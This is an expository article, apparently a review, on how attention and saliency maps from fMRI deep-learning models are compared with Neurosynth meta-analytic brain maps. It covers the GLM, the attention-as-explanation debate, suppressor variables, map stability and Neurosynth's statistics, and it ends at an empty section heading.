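# Comparing the attention maps of fMRI models with Neurosynth and other meta-analytic brain maps

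## Brain scans, the models trained on them, and the comparison in outline

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records brain activity non-invasively. Researchers train neural networks on fMRI scans to identify what a person is doing in the scanner or to suggest a diagnosis. These networks don't give reasons for their answers, so researchers often add an explanation map, which scores each part of the scan by how much it contributed to the answer. Many then compare this map with a meta-analytic map, which summarises where published studies reported activity in connection with a word such as "face" or "ADHD" (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder). If the two maps look alike, researchers usually treat the similarity as evidence in favour of the network. The strength of that evidence depends on how each map was made, and both begin with fMRI scans.

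### What an fMRI scan records

An fMRI scanner measures the activity of neurons indirectly, through changes in the blood. Haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen, weakens the scanner's signal once it has released its oxygen. When neurons in a region become more active, the blood vessels there deliver more oxygen than the neurons use, so the share of oxygen-poor haemoglobin falls and the signal rises. This signal is called the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

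The fMRI signal responds slowly to neural activity. According to *The Statistical Analysis of fMRI Data* (Lindquist, 2008), it starts to rise about 2 seconds after the activity begins and peaks 5 to 8 seconds after the activity peaks. The signal then dips below its resting level for roughly 10 seconds. Researchers call the whole curve the haemodynamic response.

A scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and gives one reading for each. One full set of readings is called a volume. According to Lindquist, a typical volume measures 64 × 64 × 30 voxels, or 122,880 in all, and takes about 2 seconds to collect. A session repeats this between 100 and 2,000 times, producing a time series for every voxel.

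Researchers still disagree about how faithfully fMRI's BOLD signal reflects neural activity. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured oxygen use alongside the BOLD signal in 40 healthy people who did mental arithmetic and recalled events from their own lives. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. The networks learn from BOLD scans, and most of the studies behind a meta-analytic map also used them. The two maps could therefore agree closely on where the BOLD signal changes and still both be misleading about neural activity.

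### Standard space and atlases

Brains differ in size and shape, so the same position in two people's scans may fall in different structures. To correct for this, software stretches and bends each scan until the brain fits a template. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Soares, Magalhães and colleagues, 2016) describes the two usual templates: the Talairach template, which comes from one person's brain, and MNI152, which is an average of many. After this step, a set of three coordinates refers to the same place, or nearly the same place, in every study. *neuromaps*, which presents a toolbox for comparing brain maps, notes that "MNI-152 space" exists in several versions, and that templates in the wider MNI family differ enough to affect later analysis.

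A network's map can be laid over a map from the literature only if both use the same coordinates, but warping scans into those coordinates blurs them. Lindquist notes that warping can misplace activity in a small structure or lose it altogether. Most researchers then also smooth the images, mixing each voxel with its neighbours over a width of 4 to 12 millimetres. Smoothing reduces noise and masks remaining differences in anatomy, but it also makes neighbouring voxels more alike.

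Many models receive averages over brain regions instead of individual voxels. An atlas divides the template brain into regions called parcels, and the researcher averages the voxels inside each parcel into one value per time point. This reduces the scan to a table of regions by time, which takes far less computing power to process. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *SLIM-Brain*, argue against the practice. They say that no one atlas is best for every purpose, that results from different atlases are hard to compare, and that averaging destroys the detail within a parcel. If a study treats the amygdala (a small structure deep in the temporal lobe) as one parcel, neither its model nor its explanation map can distinguish the amygdala's parts.

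### Task scans, resting scans and the general linear model

In a task scan, the person does something on a schedule. A block design alternates blocks of one kind, such as 25 seconds of faces, with blocks of something else, while an event-related design presents brief events in a mixed order. In a resting-state scan, the person lies still with no task. The signal still fluctuates, typically over cycles of 10 to 100 seconds according to the review *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*. Researchers treat regions whose fluctuations rise and fall together as functionally connected.

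Soares and colleagues list planning before brain surgery among the clinical uses of fMRI, and say much of the interest in resting scans arises because the patient need not take part actively. For training a network, a task scan provides a label for each moment, because the schedule records what was on the screen, while a resting scan has labels only for the person as a whole, such as age or diagnosis.

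The standard tool for task scans is the general linear model (GLM). Suppose a person sees faces in some blocks and places in others. For each condition the analyst draws up an on-off schedule, then delays and spreads it to match the haemodynamic response. This yields the signal that a voxel would show if it responded to that condition. The model for one voxel is then

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε

where y is the voxel's recorded time series, x₁ and x₂ are the expected signals for faces and for places, and ε is noise. Fitting the model gives β₁ and β₂, the strength of the voxel's response to each condition. The difference β₁ − β₂, which statisticians call a contrast, estimates how much more the voxel responds to faces than to places, and a t-test compares that difference with its uncertainty. The software repeats the procedure at every voxel and produces a map of the test results. Across 100,000 voxels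 with no real effect in any of them, an ordinary 5% threshold would still let through about 5,000, so researchers apply stricter ones.

Any such map depends on what the experimenter compared the faces with. Comparing faces with a blank screen gives a different pattern from comparing them with places, because the blank-screen comparison also shows everything that responds to pictures in general.

Subedi, Rajakaruna and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven techniques for translational neuroscience and personalized neuro-health*, still describe this voxel-by-voxel model as the dominant framework for classical fMRI analysis. Meta-analytic maps mostly summarize GLM results, because published studies usually report the peaks of their maps as coordinates in standard space. Neurosynth, the automated database from which most meta-analytic maps in this field come, is built from those coordinates.

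### What a trained network does with the same data

The GLM uses the task to predict the signal in each voxel separately. A network instead takes the scan as input, often the whole brain at once, and predicts a label.

Because of this reversal, a network's map can differ from a GLM map. If two regions both respond strongly to faces and carry the same information, the GLM will mark both, but a network can use just one without losing accuracy. The network may also use a region that hardly responds to faces, if activity there helps to rule out places. Some mismatch between a network's map and the literature is therefore expected even when nothing has gone wrong.

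*Analyzing Neuroimaging Data Through Recurrent Deep Learning Models* (Thomas, Heekeren and colleagues, 2019) introduces DeepLight, a network that uses fMRI scans to identify whether a person is looking at a face, body, place or tool. The scans came from the Human Connectome Project, a large open collection, and covered 100 people who saw each category in separate 25-second blocks while doing a memory task. The scanner recorded a volume of 2-millimetre voxels every 0.72 seconds. DeepLight cuts each volume into horizontal slices, condenses each slice into a list of features, combines the slices in order from both ends of the stack, and gives a probability for each of the four categories.

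After training on data from 70 people, DeepLight correctly labelled 68.3% of the volumes from the other 30, compared with about 25% expected by chance. It correctly labelled 69.9% of the face volumes. Accuracy averaged about 80% in the middle and later parts of a block, which fits the slow build-up of the haemodynamic response.

Diagnosis is harder. Wang and colleagues first trained their SLIM-Brain model on 4,129 scanning sessions without diagnostic labels, then adjusted it to classify people in ADHD-200, a public collection of scans for studying ADHD. It was right 63.5% of the time. The seven other models they tested on this task scored between 54% and 62%.

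### The comparison, step by step

The check that follows training has much the same outline whether the label is "face" or "ADHD":

1. Train a network to predict the label, and test it on people whose scans played no part in the training.
2. Extract an explanation map, which scores each voxel or parcel for its part in the network's output.
3. Obtain a reference map for a term that matches the label, usually from Neurosynth.
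4. Measure how well the two maps agree.

For the second step, Thomas and colleagues worked backwards from DeepLight's output through its layers to score how much each voxel contributed. They did this only for volumes that DeepLight had labelled correctly, reasoning that a meaningful link between scan and label can be assumed only when the network gets the label right. This is sensible, but it means the map doesn't show which voxels contributed to DeepLight's mistakes. They averaged the scores for each person, then across the group, and kept the 10% of voxels with the highest values.

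They used the Neurosynth map for "face" as their reference and picked out two regions from it where they expected a link with face viewing: the amygdala and the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain that contains the fusiform face area. They measured agreement for individual people with an overlap score from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. DeepLight's maps scored higher than those from the GLM and two older decoding methods for faces, bodies and places, but the GLM and one of the older methods did better for tools.

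The group map for faces included the right fusiform face area. It missed the left one, as did every other method in the study. It also included two areas outside the list of expected regions, the orbitofrontal cortex (just above the eyes) and the temporal pole (the front tip of the temporal lobe). Thomas and colleagues cited research that links the orbitofrontal cortex to emotion in faces and the temporal pole to working out what other people think and want, and concluded that these roles do not contradict the finding. They may be right, but the check becomes very easy to pass if a region inside the reference map counts as confirmation and a region outside it needs only a plausible explanation, because the literature on the brain is so large that one can be found for most regions.

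The maps compared in the third step also reflect different contrasts. DeepLight chose among four categories, so its evidence for "face" is evidence for a face rather than a body, a place or a tool, while the Neurosynth map pools studies that compared faces with many different things.

Wang and colleagues compared SLIM-Brain's map for ADHD with the Neurosynth map for the same term and reported that the two "substantially overlap", but they didn't quantify the overlap. The reference map can also come from a source other than a meta-analysis. *SIM* (2025) describes a model trained on scans of people watching films. Its developers averaged the model's attention maps within the parcels of an atlas and correlated them with established maps of the brain's functional networks.

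### Two questions about the result

*Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) surveys about 409 neuroimaging studies and distinguishes two aims of explaining a model. One is to debug and validate the model, and the other is to learn something new about the brain.

For faces, the first aim is to check whether DeepLight identifies face viewing from the brain's response to faces or from something incidental in the data, such as a habit of moving the head during face blocks. This check judges the model against established neuroscience. The second aim is to learn about people, for instance whether the temporal pole takes part in looking at faces. This uses the model as a measuring instrument, so someone must already have shown that it works.

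If researchers trust an attention map because it agrees with what they already knew, they have learned little from it. If it disagrees, they have found either a new fact about the brain or a fault in the model, and they cannot tell which from the comparison alone. Ground truth would settle the question, but Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024) point out in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, a review of 75 studies, that it is typically unavailable, so researchers use the meta-analytic map instead.

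Clinicians care mostly about the soundness of the model. Munroe and colleagues write that an explanation can help a doctor verify a prediction and discuss it with the patient, and can help developers find cases where a model reached the right decision for the wrong reason. They also give a legal reason, since European data protection law requires "information about the logic involved", which an opaque network cannot supply. SLIM-Brain is 63.5% accurate on ADHD, so more than a third of its answers are wrong, and a doctor would want to know which ones. A match between a group's average map and the literature doesn't help with that, because it gives no information about the individual patient.

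The comparison also cannot replace a clinical trial. In *Large-Scale Foundation Models and AI Systems for Neuroscience*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a substantial gap between the reported performance of large models of brain data and the evidence that would justify clinical use. Much of that performance comes from analyses of data already collected, often at a single site, and few studies have followed new patients at several hospitals.

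## What attention and saliency maps show about a model

Researchers extract explanation maps in two main ways. Some use the attention weights that a transformer computes while making its prediction. Others compute a saliency map afterwards from how the trained network's output depends on each voxel. Neither method measures how strongly a region responds to a task, which is what the GLM measures and most meta-analytic maps summarise.

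### From attention weights to one value per parcel

A transformer is a neural network that splits its input into pieces called tokens and mixes information between them. An attention weight sets how much information one token receives from another.

*Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (Feng, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) uses this mechanism to connect brain scans to an image generator. Its model, NeuroAdapter, is designed to reconstruct a photograph from a brain scan of a person looking at it. The model turns each parcel's activity into a token, a list of 768 numbers. The generator starts with random noise and turns it into an image in 50 steps. At each step, every position in the emerging image takes in information from the parcels.

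To set the weights, the model computes a list of numbers called a query for each image position and two lists for each parcel, a key and a value. The weight that position i gives to parcel j is

A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where q_i is the query, k_j is the key, d is the length of each list, and the sum runs over all parcels. This formula is the softmax function. The product q_i · k_j is large when query and key match, the exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights for one position add up to 1. Three parcels with scaled products of 2, 1 and 0 would get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The position then receives the weighted sum of the parcels' values, Σ_j A_ij v_j.

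That gives one table of weights, with a row for each image position and a column for each parcel. The model has many such tables, because each layer runs several copies of the calculation side by side, called heads, and there are several layers. Feng and colleagues reduce them to one number per parcel by averaging over everything else:

B_j = (1 / (H Σ_ℓ n_ℓ)) Σ_ℓ Σ_h Σ_i A_ij

Here H is the number of heads, n_ℓ is the number of image positions in layer ℓ, and the sums run over layers, heads and positions. The B values add up to 1, so an even split across this model's 200 parcels would give each one 0.005. Feng and colleagues then averaged over the 50 steps and plotted the result on the cortical surface in five bands, from the top fifth of parcels to the bottom fifth. *Perception Activator* (2025) describes a similar reduction, which averages over image positions to get one score per brain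 region.

Averaging attention maps across heads hides differences between the heads. *SIM* kept six attention maps separate and correlated each with 50 topic maps from Neurosynth. It reported that different heads specialise in different functional networks.

Choices made before training also shape the map. Feng and colleagues started from 500 parcels in each hemisphere and kept the 100 in each with the best signal-to-noise ratio. The other 800 parcels have no attention value, so a fair comparison with a reference map has to leave them out. The weights are also relative, since they must add up to 1 even when no parcel is informative, and one parcel's weight can rise only if another's falls.

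### Why a large weight can mean a small contribution

The output depends on the values as well as the weights. Suppose a model attends to two regions, and each region's value is a single number. Region A has weight 0.7 and value 0.1, so it adds 0.07 to the output. Region B has weight 0.3 and value 2, so it adds 0.6. Region B supplies about 90% of the total, but region A looks more than twice as important on the attention map.

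In a real model the values are lists of numbers, but the problem is the same. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods for language models, cites work by Kobayashi and colleagues that corrects for this by taking into account how large the values are. A raw attention map also doesn't show whether a region pushes the output up or down. If region B's value were −2, it would push the output down by 0.6, and the map would look the same.

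Depth adds a further complication. After the first layer, the token for a parcel no longer holds information from that parcel alone. A method called attention rollout tries to trace the mixture back to the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of the mathematics of explanation methods, gives the formula as a product over layers:

Ã = Π_ℓ (A_ℓ + I) / 2

A_ℓ is the table of attention weights in layer ℓ, and the identity matrix I represents the part of each token that skips the attention step. Suppose that in the first layer, parcel A's token puts a weight of 0.6 on parcel B and 0.4 on itself. Rollout then treats the new token as 0.7 A and 0.3 B. If the next layer gives that token a share of 0.5, rollout assigns 0.35 to A and 0.15 to B. Rollout still ignores the values, so it would be just as wrong about the two-region example above.

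### The dispute over attention as explanation

The argument over whether attention weights explain a prediction began with language models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested networks on a range of text tasks and reported that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of which words mattered. They also reported that very different sets of weights could lead to equivalent predictions.

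Different attention weights can give the same output. If two regions both have a value of 1, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9. This is a concern in fMRI, where neighbouring parcels often carry nearly the same signal.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and changed the weights freely, separately for each example, so a trained model might never produce the resulting alternatives. They also argued that whether attention is an explanation depends on what one means by "explanation". *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) summarizes this point as "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention can be one explanation without being the only one.

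Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of when attention is informative:

- compare the model with one whose weights are all equal
- measure how much the weights vary between training runs with different random starting points
- freeze the weights and see whether they help a simpler network
- train a whole model to reach the same predictions with different attention

The simpler network performed poorly with the alternative weights, which suggests that the original weights had captured something about the task that the alternatives had not.

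In a third paper from 2019, Serrano and Smith removed words and checked how the prediction changed. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), removing high-attention words often changed little, while removing low-attention words sometimes ruined the prediction. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that Serrano and Smith also found that attention multiplied by its gradient ranked the words better than attention alone.

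Jain and Wallace's second finding matters more for the comparison with Neurosynth than the reply suggests. If two very different attention maps fit the same predictions and only one resembles the "face" map, the resemblance reveals little about what the predictions depend on. One of several possible explanations may still be enough for a user who wants some insight into a model. However, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides relied mainly on experiments. Those experiments used text, so it is an open question how far either result applies to brain scans.

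More recent work mostly accepts that raw attention weights are weak evidence, but differs on what to add to them. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* concludes that the weights are not enough to establish causal importance and favours experiments that alter individual heads. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* keeps the weights but checks them by deleting the sentences with the highest attention. Feng and colleagues similarly ran a separate check on NeuroAdapter by masking brain regions. Rahman and colleagues argue more generally that, in neuroimaging, an explanation built into a model still needs validation after training.

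*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes another approach, Grad-SAM, which multiplies each attention weight by the positive part of its gradient. The gradient is the rate at which the output would change if that weight changed. In the two-region example, the gradient for each region's weight is the region's value, so the product recovers the true contributions of 0.07 and 0.6.

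### Three families of saliency method

Saliency maps can be computed for models other than transformers. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023), in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, sort the methods common in fMRI research into sensitivity analyses, reference-based attributions and backward decompositions. To see how these differ, suppose a model's output is f = 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the readings from regions 1 and 2. In one scan, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4, so the output is 6.

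**Gradients.** A sensitivity analysis measures how much the output would change if a voxel's reading changed slightly:

r_n = |∂f / ∂x_n|

In the example, region 1 scores 2 and region 2 scores 1, whatever the readings are. The absolute value removes the sign, so the map doesn't show whether a voxel raises or lowers the output. Gradients can differ sharply between almost identical inputs, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the scan. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack used 50 copies.

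**Reference-based methods.** These compare the scan with a reference input b, such as an image of zeros, and divide up the resulting difference in output. Integrated gradients does this by adding up the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the scan:

r_n = (x_n − b_n) ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂x_n dα

With a reference of zeros, region 1 scores 2 and region 2 scores 4. The scores add up to 6, the difference between the model's output for the scan (6) and its output for the reference (0). If the reference is instead an average scan in which region 1 reads 0 and region 2 reads 4, region 1 still scores 2, but region 2 scores 0 because its reading matches the average. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack computed scores with both kinds of reference and averaged them, which in this example would give each region a score of 2.

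DeepLift divides up the same difference in a single pass through the network:

r_n = (x_n − b_n) m_n, with Σ_n r_n = f(x) − f(b)

DeepLift uses a multiplier m_n in place of the slope at one point. For a unit with a curved response, the multiplier is the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input, and DeepLift chains these ratios through the layers. In the linear example, this gives the same scores as integrated gradients.

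Integrated gradients and DeepLift give different results from a plain gradient when the output has levelled off. For example, a model with one voxel might have an output that rises with the reading up to 1 and then stays at 1. At a reading of 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map leaves the voxel blank even though it is the only reason for the output. With a reference of zero, integrated gradients and DeepLift both give the voxel a score of 1. However, both methods always give a score of zero to a voxel whose reading equals the reference, so if a region's inactivity is a clue to the answer, a zero reference will hide it.

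**Backward decomposition.** Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and shares it out among the units in the layer below, then repeats this until it reaches the voxels:

r_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj) r_j

Here a_i is the activity of unit i, w_ij is the weight of its connection to unit j in the layer above, and r_j is the relevance unit j has already received. Each unit gets relevance in proportion to what it sent upwards. In the example, region 1 contributed 2 of the 6 and region 2 contributed 4, so their scores are 2 and 4. This basic rule keeps the total constant from layer to layer, so the voxel scores add up to the output. DeepLight's maps were made with a method of this kind. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a version for transformers that passes relevance through the attention layers and also keeps the total constant there.

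A gradient map shows which reading the output is most sensitive to, a reference-based map shows what accounts for the difference from a comparison scan, and a backward decomposition shows how this scan's output divides among its voxels. All of the scores in the example are correct, but the gradient ranks region 1 first, while relevance propagation ranks region 2 first. If the reference map highlights only region 1, whether the model appears to agree with the literature depends on the method. A researcher who tries several methods and reports the map that looks most familiar is therefore choosing the result.

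### Suppressor variables

A network can also have good reason to give weight to a region that contains no information about the task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show this with two measurement channels:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The signal s is what the researcher wants to detect, such as the response to a face, and the distractor d is something irrelevant, such as the heartbeat. Channel 1 records both (x₁ = s + d), and channel 2 records only the distractor (x₂ = d). A reading of 4 on channel 1 could be a face response of 1 plus a heartbeat of 3, or a heartbeat of 4 and no face response. Subtracting channel 2 recovers the signal exactly. The best linear model therefore has weights of 1 and −1, so the channel with no face signal gets a weight of the same size as the one that has it. Statisticians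 call a variable like x₂ a suppressor.

The GLM would find a face response in channel 1 and none in channel 2. A gradient map gives both channels a score of 1. In a scan where s is 1 and d is 3, integrated gradients with a zero reference and layer-wise relevance propagation both give channel 1 a score of 4 and channel 2 a score of −3. These scores correctly describe how the model computes its output, but they don't show where the brain responds to faces.

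The weight on a suppressor can be larger than the weight on the channel that carries the signal. In the more general version of the example in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, the distractor can have a different strength in each channel. Without other noise, the weaker the distractor is in channel 2, the more weight the model has to give that channel. If channel 2 picks up the heartbeat at a quarter of its strength in channel 1, the model has to multiply channel 2 by 4 to cancel it.

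Suppressors do not always have negative weights. Haufe and colleagues constructed a second case in which the average reading of channel 1 differs between two conditions, the average reading of channel 2 does not, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. Channel 1 alone correlates 0.83 with the condition, and channel 2 alone correlates 0.04. The best combination correlates 0.92. Both of its weights are positive, and channel 2 gets twice the weight of channel 1 even though it has no information about the condition.

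A model's agreement with activation maps from the literature can therefore fall as the model gets better at removing noise. An activation map of the second case would show only channel 1. A cruder model that used channel 1 alone would match that map perfectly, while the better model would match it badly.

Haufe and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the GLM and the classifier working in opposite directions. They call the GLM a forward model, whose weights form an activation pattern, and the classifier a backward model, whose weights form an extraction filter. Comparing a classifier's weights with a Neurosynth map therefore means comparing a filter with a pattern. The filter has to both amplify the signal and cancel the noise, and nobody can tell from a single weight which of the two it does.

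For a linear model there is an exact conversion. If w is the filter, Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the measurements and σ² is the variance of the model's output, the activation pattern is

a = Σ_x w / σ²

Each entry is proportional to the covariance between one channel and the model's output. In the first example, with s and d unrelated, the pattern is correctly 1 for channel 1 and 0 for channel 2. This makes the map suitable for comparison with activation maps. However, Haufe and colleagues note that for ordinary least-squares decoding, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each channel and the label, which a researcher could compute without training a model. The converted map may then agree closely with the literature simply because the data agree with it.

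Deep networks have no equally simple conversion, and saliency methods don't remove the problem. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived how a range of popular methods behave in a two-variable problem. Most of them gave importance to the suppressor when the noise in the two variables was correlated. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) list gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation among the methods affected. They conclude that such methods can't straightforwardly be used to validate a model against expert knowledge, because an expert would often not expect the suppressor to matter.

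Their medical example is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model gives age weight to correct for that rise. A doctor who saw "age" highlighted might reject the model for using an irrelevant fact, even though the model had used it properly. In fMRI, the model's map alone doesn't show whether a highlighted region outside the reference map is a suppressor, a shortcut or a real discovery, or whether a region inside the reference map is highlighted because the model uses its noise.

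How much this distorts a particular map depends on the data. A region helps as a suppressor only if it shares noise with an informative region, and cancelling that noise matters most when the signal is weak. Both conditions are common in fMRI, where breathing, heartbeat and head movement affect many regions at once. Haufe and colleagues note that channels in real neuroimaging data are hardly ever uncorrelated, so researchers can rarely interpret filter weights directly.

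Explanation maps can also miss regions that are involved in a task, because a network doesn't need voxels that duplicate others. In the face-viewing maps of Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, several methods left out parts of the temporal and parietal lobes that appeared in the GLM map. A blank area on an explanation map is therefore poor evidence that the region is not involved.

### Other quantities under the name of attention

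An "attention map" can be averaged attention weights, the result of attention rollout, or attention weights multiplied by their gradients. In some studies, the brain map doesn't come from the transformer.

*BolT* (Bedel, Sivgin and colleagues, 2023) presents a transformer that classifies fMRI scans by task, sex or autism diagnosis. Each token combines the readings from every region in the atlas at one moment in the scan, with 400 regions in one atlas and 116 in another. BolT's attention can therefore show which moments were important, but not which regions.

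To find the important moments, Bedel and colleagues multiply the attention weights by their gradients, set negative products to zero, average over heads, and combine the results across layers. They call the highest-scoring moments landmarks and fit a separate logistic regression (a linear classifier) to them to identify the regions that matter. They report that these regions agree with established findings.

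That agreement is only indirect evidence about the transformer, for two reasons. The regression shows which regions distinguish the classes at the chosen moments, but BolT could have used different ones. The regression weights also form a filter for extracting the class signal, so a region can rank high only because it helps cancel noise in other regions. Because the regression is linear, its weights could be converted into an activation pattern, but that pattern would describe the data at those moments more than BolT's use of them.

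### Stability across training runs

Training a network starts from random weights and presents the data in random order. Rahman and colleagues note that deep networks, unlike linear or logistic regression, can reach different solutions from the same data. Brain scans make this more likely because they have many voxels and those voxels are strongly correlated. *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding* gives both features as reasons why even linear decoders may not yield a unique map.

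Of the 75 neuroimaging studies that Munroe and colleagues reviewed, 62 did not evaluate the robustness of their explanations, and only two of the others varied the random starting weights. Three studies trained the same type of model on different sources of data, and all three reported stable maps. One of them found a correlation of 0.59 between the group maps from two collections of structural brain scans, so each map accounts for only about a third of the variance in the other.

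*Signal or noise?* compared saliency maps from networks trained on the same electrocardiograms with different starting weights. The average correlation between runs was 0.82 for SmoothGrad and 0.29 for Guided GradCAM, another gradient-based method. If the differences between runs are random, the average correlation between a single run's map and a fixed reference map, such as a meta-analytic map, can't exceed the square root of the correlation between runs. That ceiling is about 0.91 for SmoothGrad and 0.54 for Guided GradCAM, even if the average map over many runs matched the reference perfectly.

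Sample size probably matters a great deal. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which networks learned to detect heat stress in coral from 13 samples. The researchers selected the most important features by gradient, then retrained the networks with a different random seed. The selections overlapped no more than expected by chance, with a stability index between 0.00 and 0.06, where 1 means identical selections. With the same seed and slightly different samples, the index rose to between 0.13 and 0.30. The starting weights influenced the selection more than the data did. A t-test gave the same features every time the seed changed.

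At the other end of the scale, *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning* reports that a model classifying people by age and sex produced consistent maps over 20 repetitions, each with 10,000 training scans. Clinical fMRI collections usually have hundreds of scans, which puts them between these two cases, so studies of that size need to measure how stable their maps are.

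Individual saliency maps are known to vary when a model is retrained with a new seed, but scoring whole regions may give more stable results. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes a method that divides images into a grid, ranks the squares by their saliency, and correlates the rankings of different models. Those correlations stayed stable when the researchers retrained the models with new seeds. Averaging an explanation map within brain parcels might also make it more stable, though it would lose detail.

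Another remedy is to train several networks and pool their maps. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack trained ten networks for each of their three datasets. On the working-memory data, which include the face trials, accuracy ranged from 71.9% to 82.0% across training runs. They combined the ten sets of maps in a group analysis that allowed for differences between runs. A pooled map is useful for studying the brain because it reduces the influence of any one run. It is less useful for checking a network that a hospital plans to use, because the ten networks may rely on different regions and the hospital will run only one of them.

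## How Neurosynth and similar databases turn papers into maps

Reference maps, like explanation maps, depend on the method that produced them. Neurosynth, the usual source of reference maps, summarises fMRI papers without anyone having to read them. Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues introduced it in *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (2011), when more than 1,000 fMRI articles were appearing each year and researchers still combined their results by hand.

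### From published tables to a map

Neurosynth makes the map for a term such as "pain" in four steps:

1. Software scans the tables in the web version of each article and extracts every row that looks like a set of brain coordinates. It ignores coordinates in the main text and in supplementary files.
2. It counts the words in the article, and tags the article with a term if that term makes up at least one word in every 1,000.
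3. For each article, it marks every voxel within 10 millimetres of a coordinate as 1 and every other voxel as 0.
4. At each voxel, it runs a statistical test that compares the articles with the tag to the articles without it.

The first version of the database held 100,953 coordinates from 3,489 articles in 17 journals, or about 29 per article. Step 3 turns each coordinate into a ball 2 centimetres across, which contains roughly 500 of Neurosynth's 2-millimetre voxels. An article counts only once at each voxel, however many of its coordinates fall nearby.

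Yarkoni and colleagues found that the exact cut-off for tagging made little difference, except that a very high one, such as one word in 100, left too few studies for most terms. They counted words in the full text, but the current site appears to use abstracts, since Neurosynth's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes comparing studies whose abstracts include a word with those whose abstracts don't. If the cut-off is still one in 1,000, a single mention in a 200-word abstract is enough to tag the study.

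This method is crude, but it works fairly well for broad topics. The software found 84% of the coordinates in a set that people had entered by hand, with a specificity of 97%. Yarkoni and colleagues also went through 265 of the "pain" studies themselves, kept the 66 that compared painful stimulation with a baseline, and ran a conventional meta-analysis on those. The resulting map had a correlation of 0.84 with the automated one.

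Narrower topics are harder to tell apart. A classifier trained to guess a study's term from its coordinates chose correctly between two terms 72% of the time, averaged over pairs of 25 common terms, but it did no better than chance at telling "executive" from "working memory". If a model's attention map matches the "working memory" map, it will therefore probably match the "executive" map about as well.

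### Two tests at every voxel

Neurosynth offers two maps for each term, each based on a different test. The uniformity test uses only the studies that use the term, and checks whether the proportion of them that report a given voxel differs from what would be expected if activity were spread evenly throughout grey matter. The association test uses the whole database, and checks whether studies that use the term report the voxel at a different rate from studies that don't.

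In both cases the software runs a chi-square test and converts the result to a z-score. The z-score is positive if the share of studies with the term that report the voxel exceeds the comparison rate. The website then hides voxels that fail a correction for multiple comparisons. On average, about 1% of the voxels left on a map should be false positives.

Suppose a database holds 10,000 studies, of which 500 use the term. One voxel appears in 20% of those 500 and in 15% of the rest:

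| | Report the voxel | Don't report it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies that use the term | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Studies that don't | 1,425 | 8,075 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,525 | 8,475 | 10,000 |

For the uniformity test, suppose an even spread would put each voxel in 5% of studies. (That is a realistic figure, because 29 balls of 500 voxels cover at most about 6% of the 231,202 voxels in Neurosynth's brain mask.) The expected counts for the 500 studies are then 25 and 475, and

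χ² = (100 − 25)² / 25 + (400 − 475)² / 475 ≈ 237

The z-score is the square root, about 15, so the voxel would stand out brightly on the uniformity map.

For the association test, let a, b, c and d be the four inner counts of the table, read from left to right and top to bottom, and let N be the total:

χ² = N(ad − bc)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] ≈ 9.2

This gives a z-score of about 3. The score drops from 15 because the other 9,500 studies also report this voxel three times as often as an even spread would predict. The region is active in many experiments. Even a z of 3 might not be significant after the website's correction for testing so many voxels.

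Suppose a new study reports this voxel, and someone wants to predict whether the study uses the term. Of the 1,525 studies that report the voxel, 100 use the term, so the probability is 6.6%, up from 5% before looking at the voxel. The association is real but nearly useless for prediction. In a database of 100,000 studies with the same percentages, the z-score would rise to almost 10, but the probability would still be 6.6%.

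A bright voxel on an association map indicates strong evidence for an association, which can be because the association itself is strong or because the database is large.

### Reverse inference

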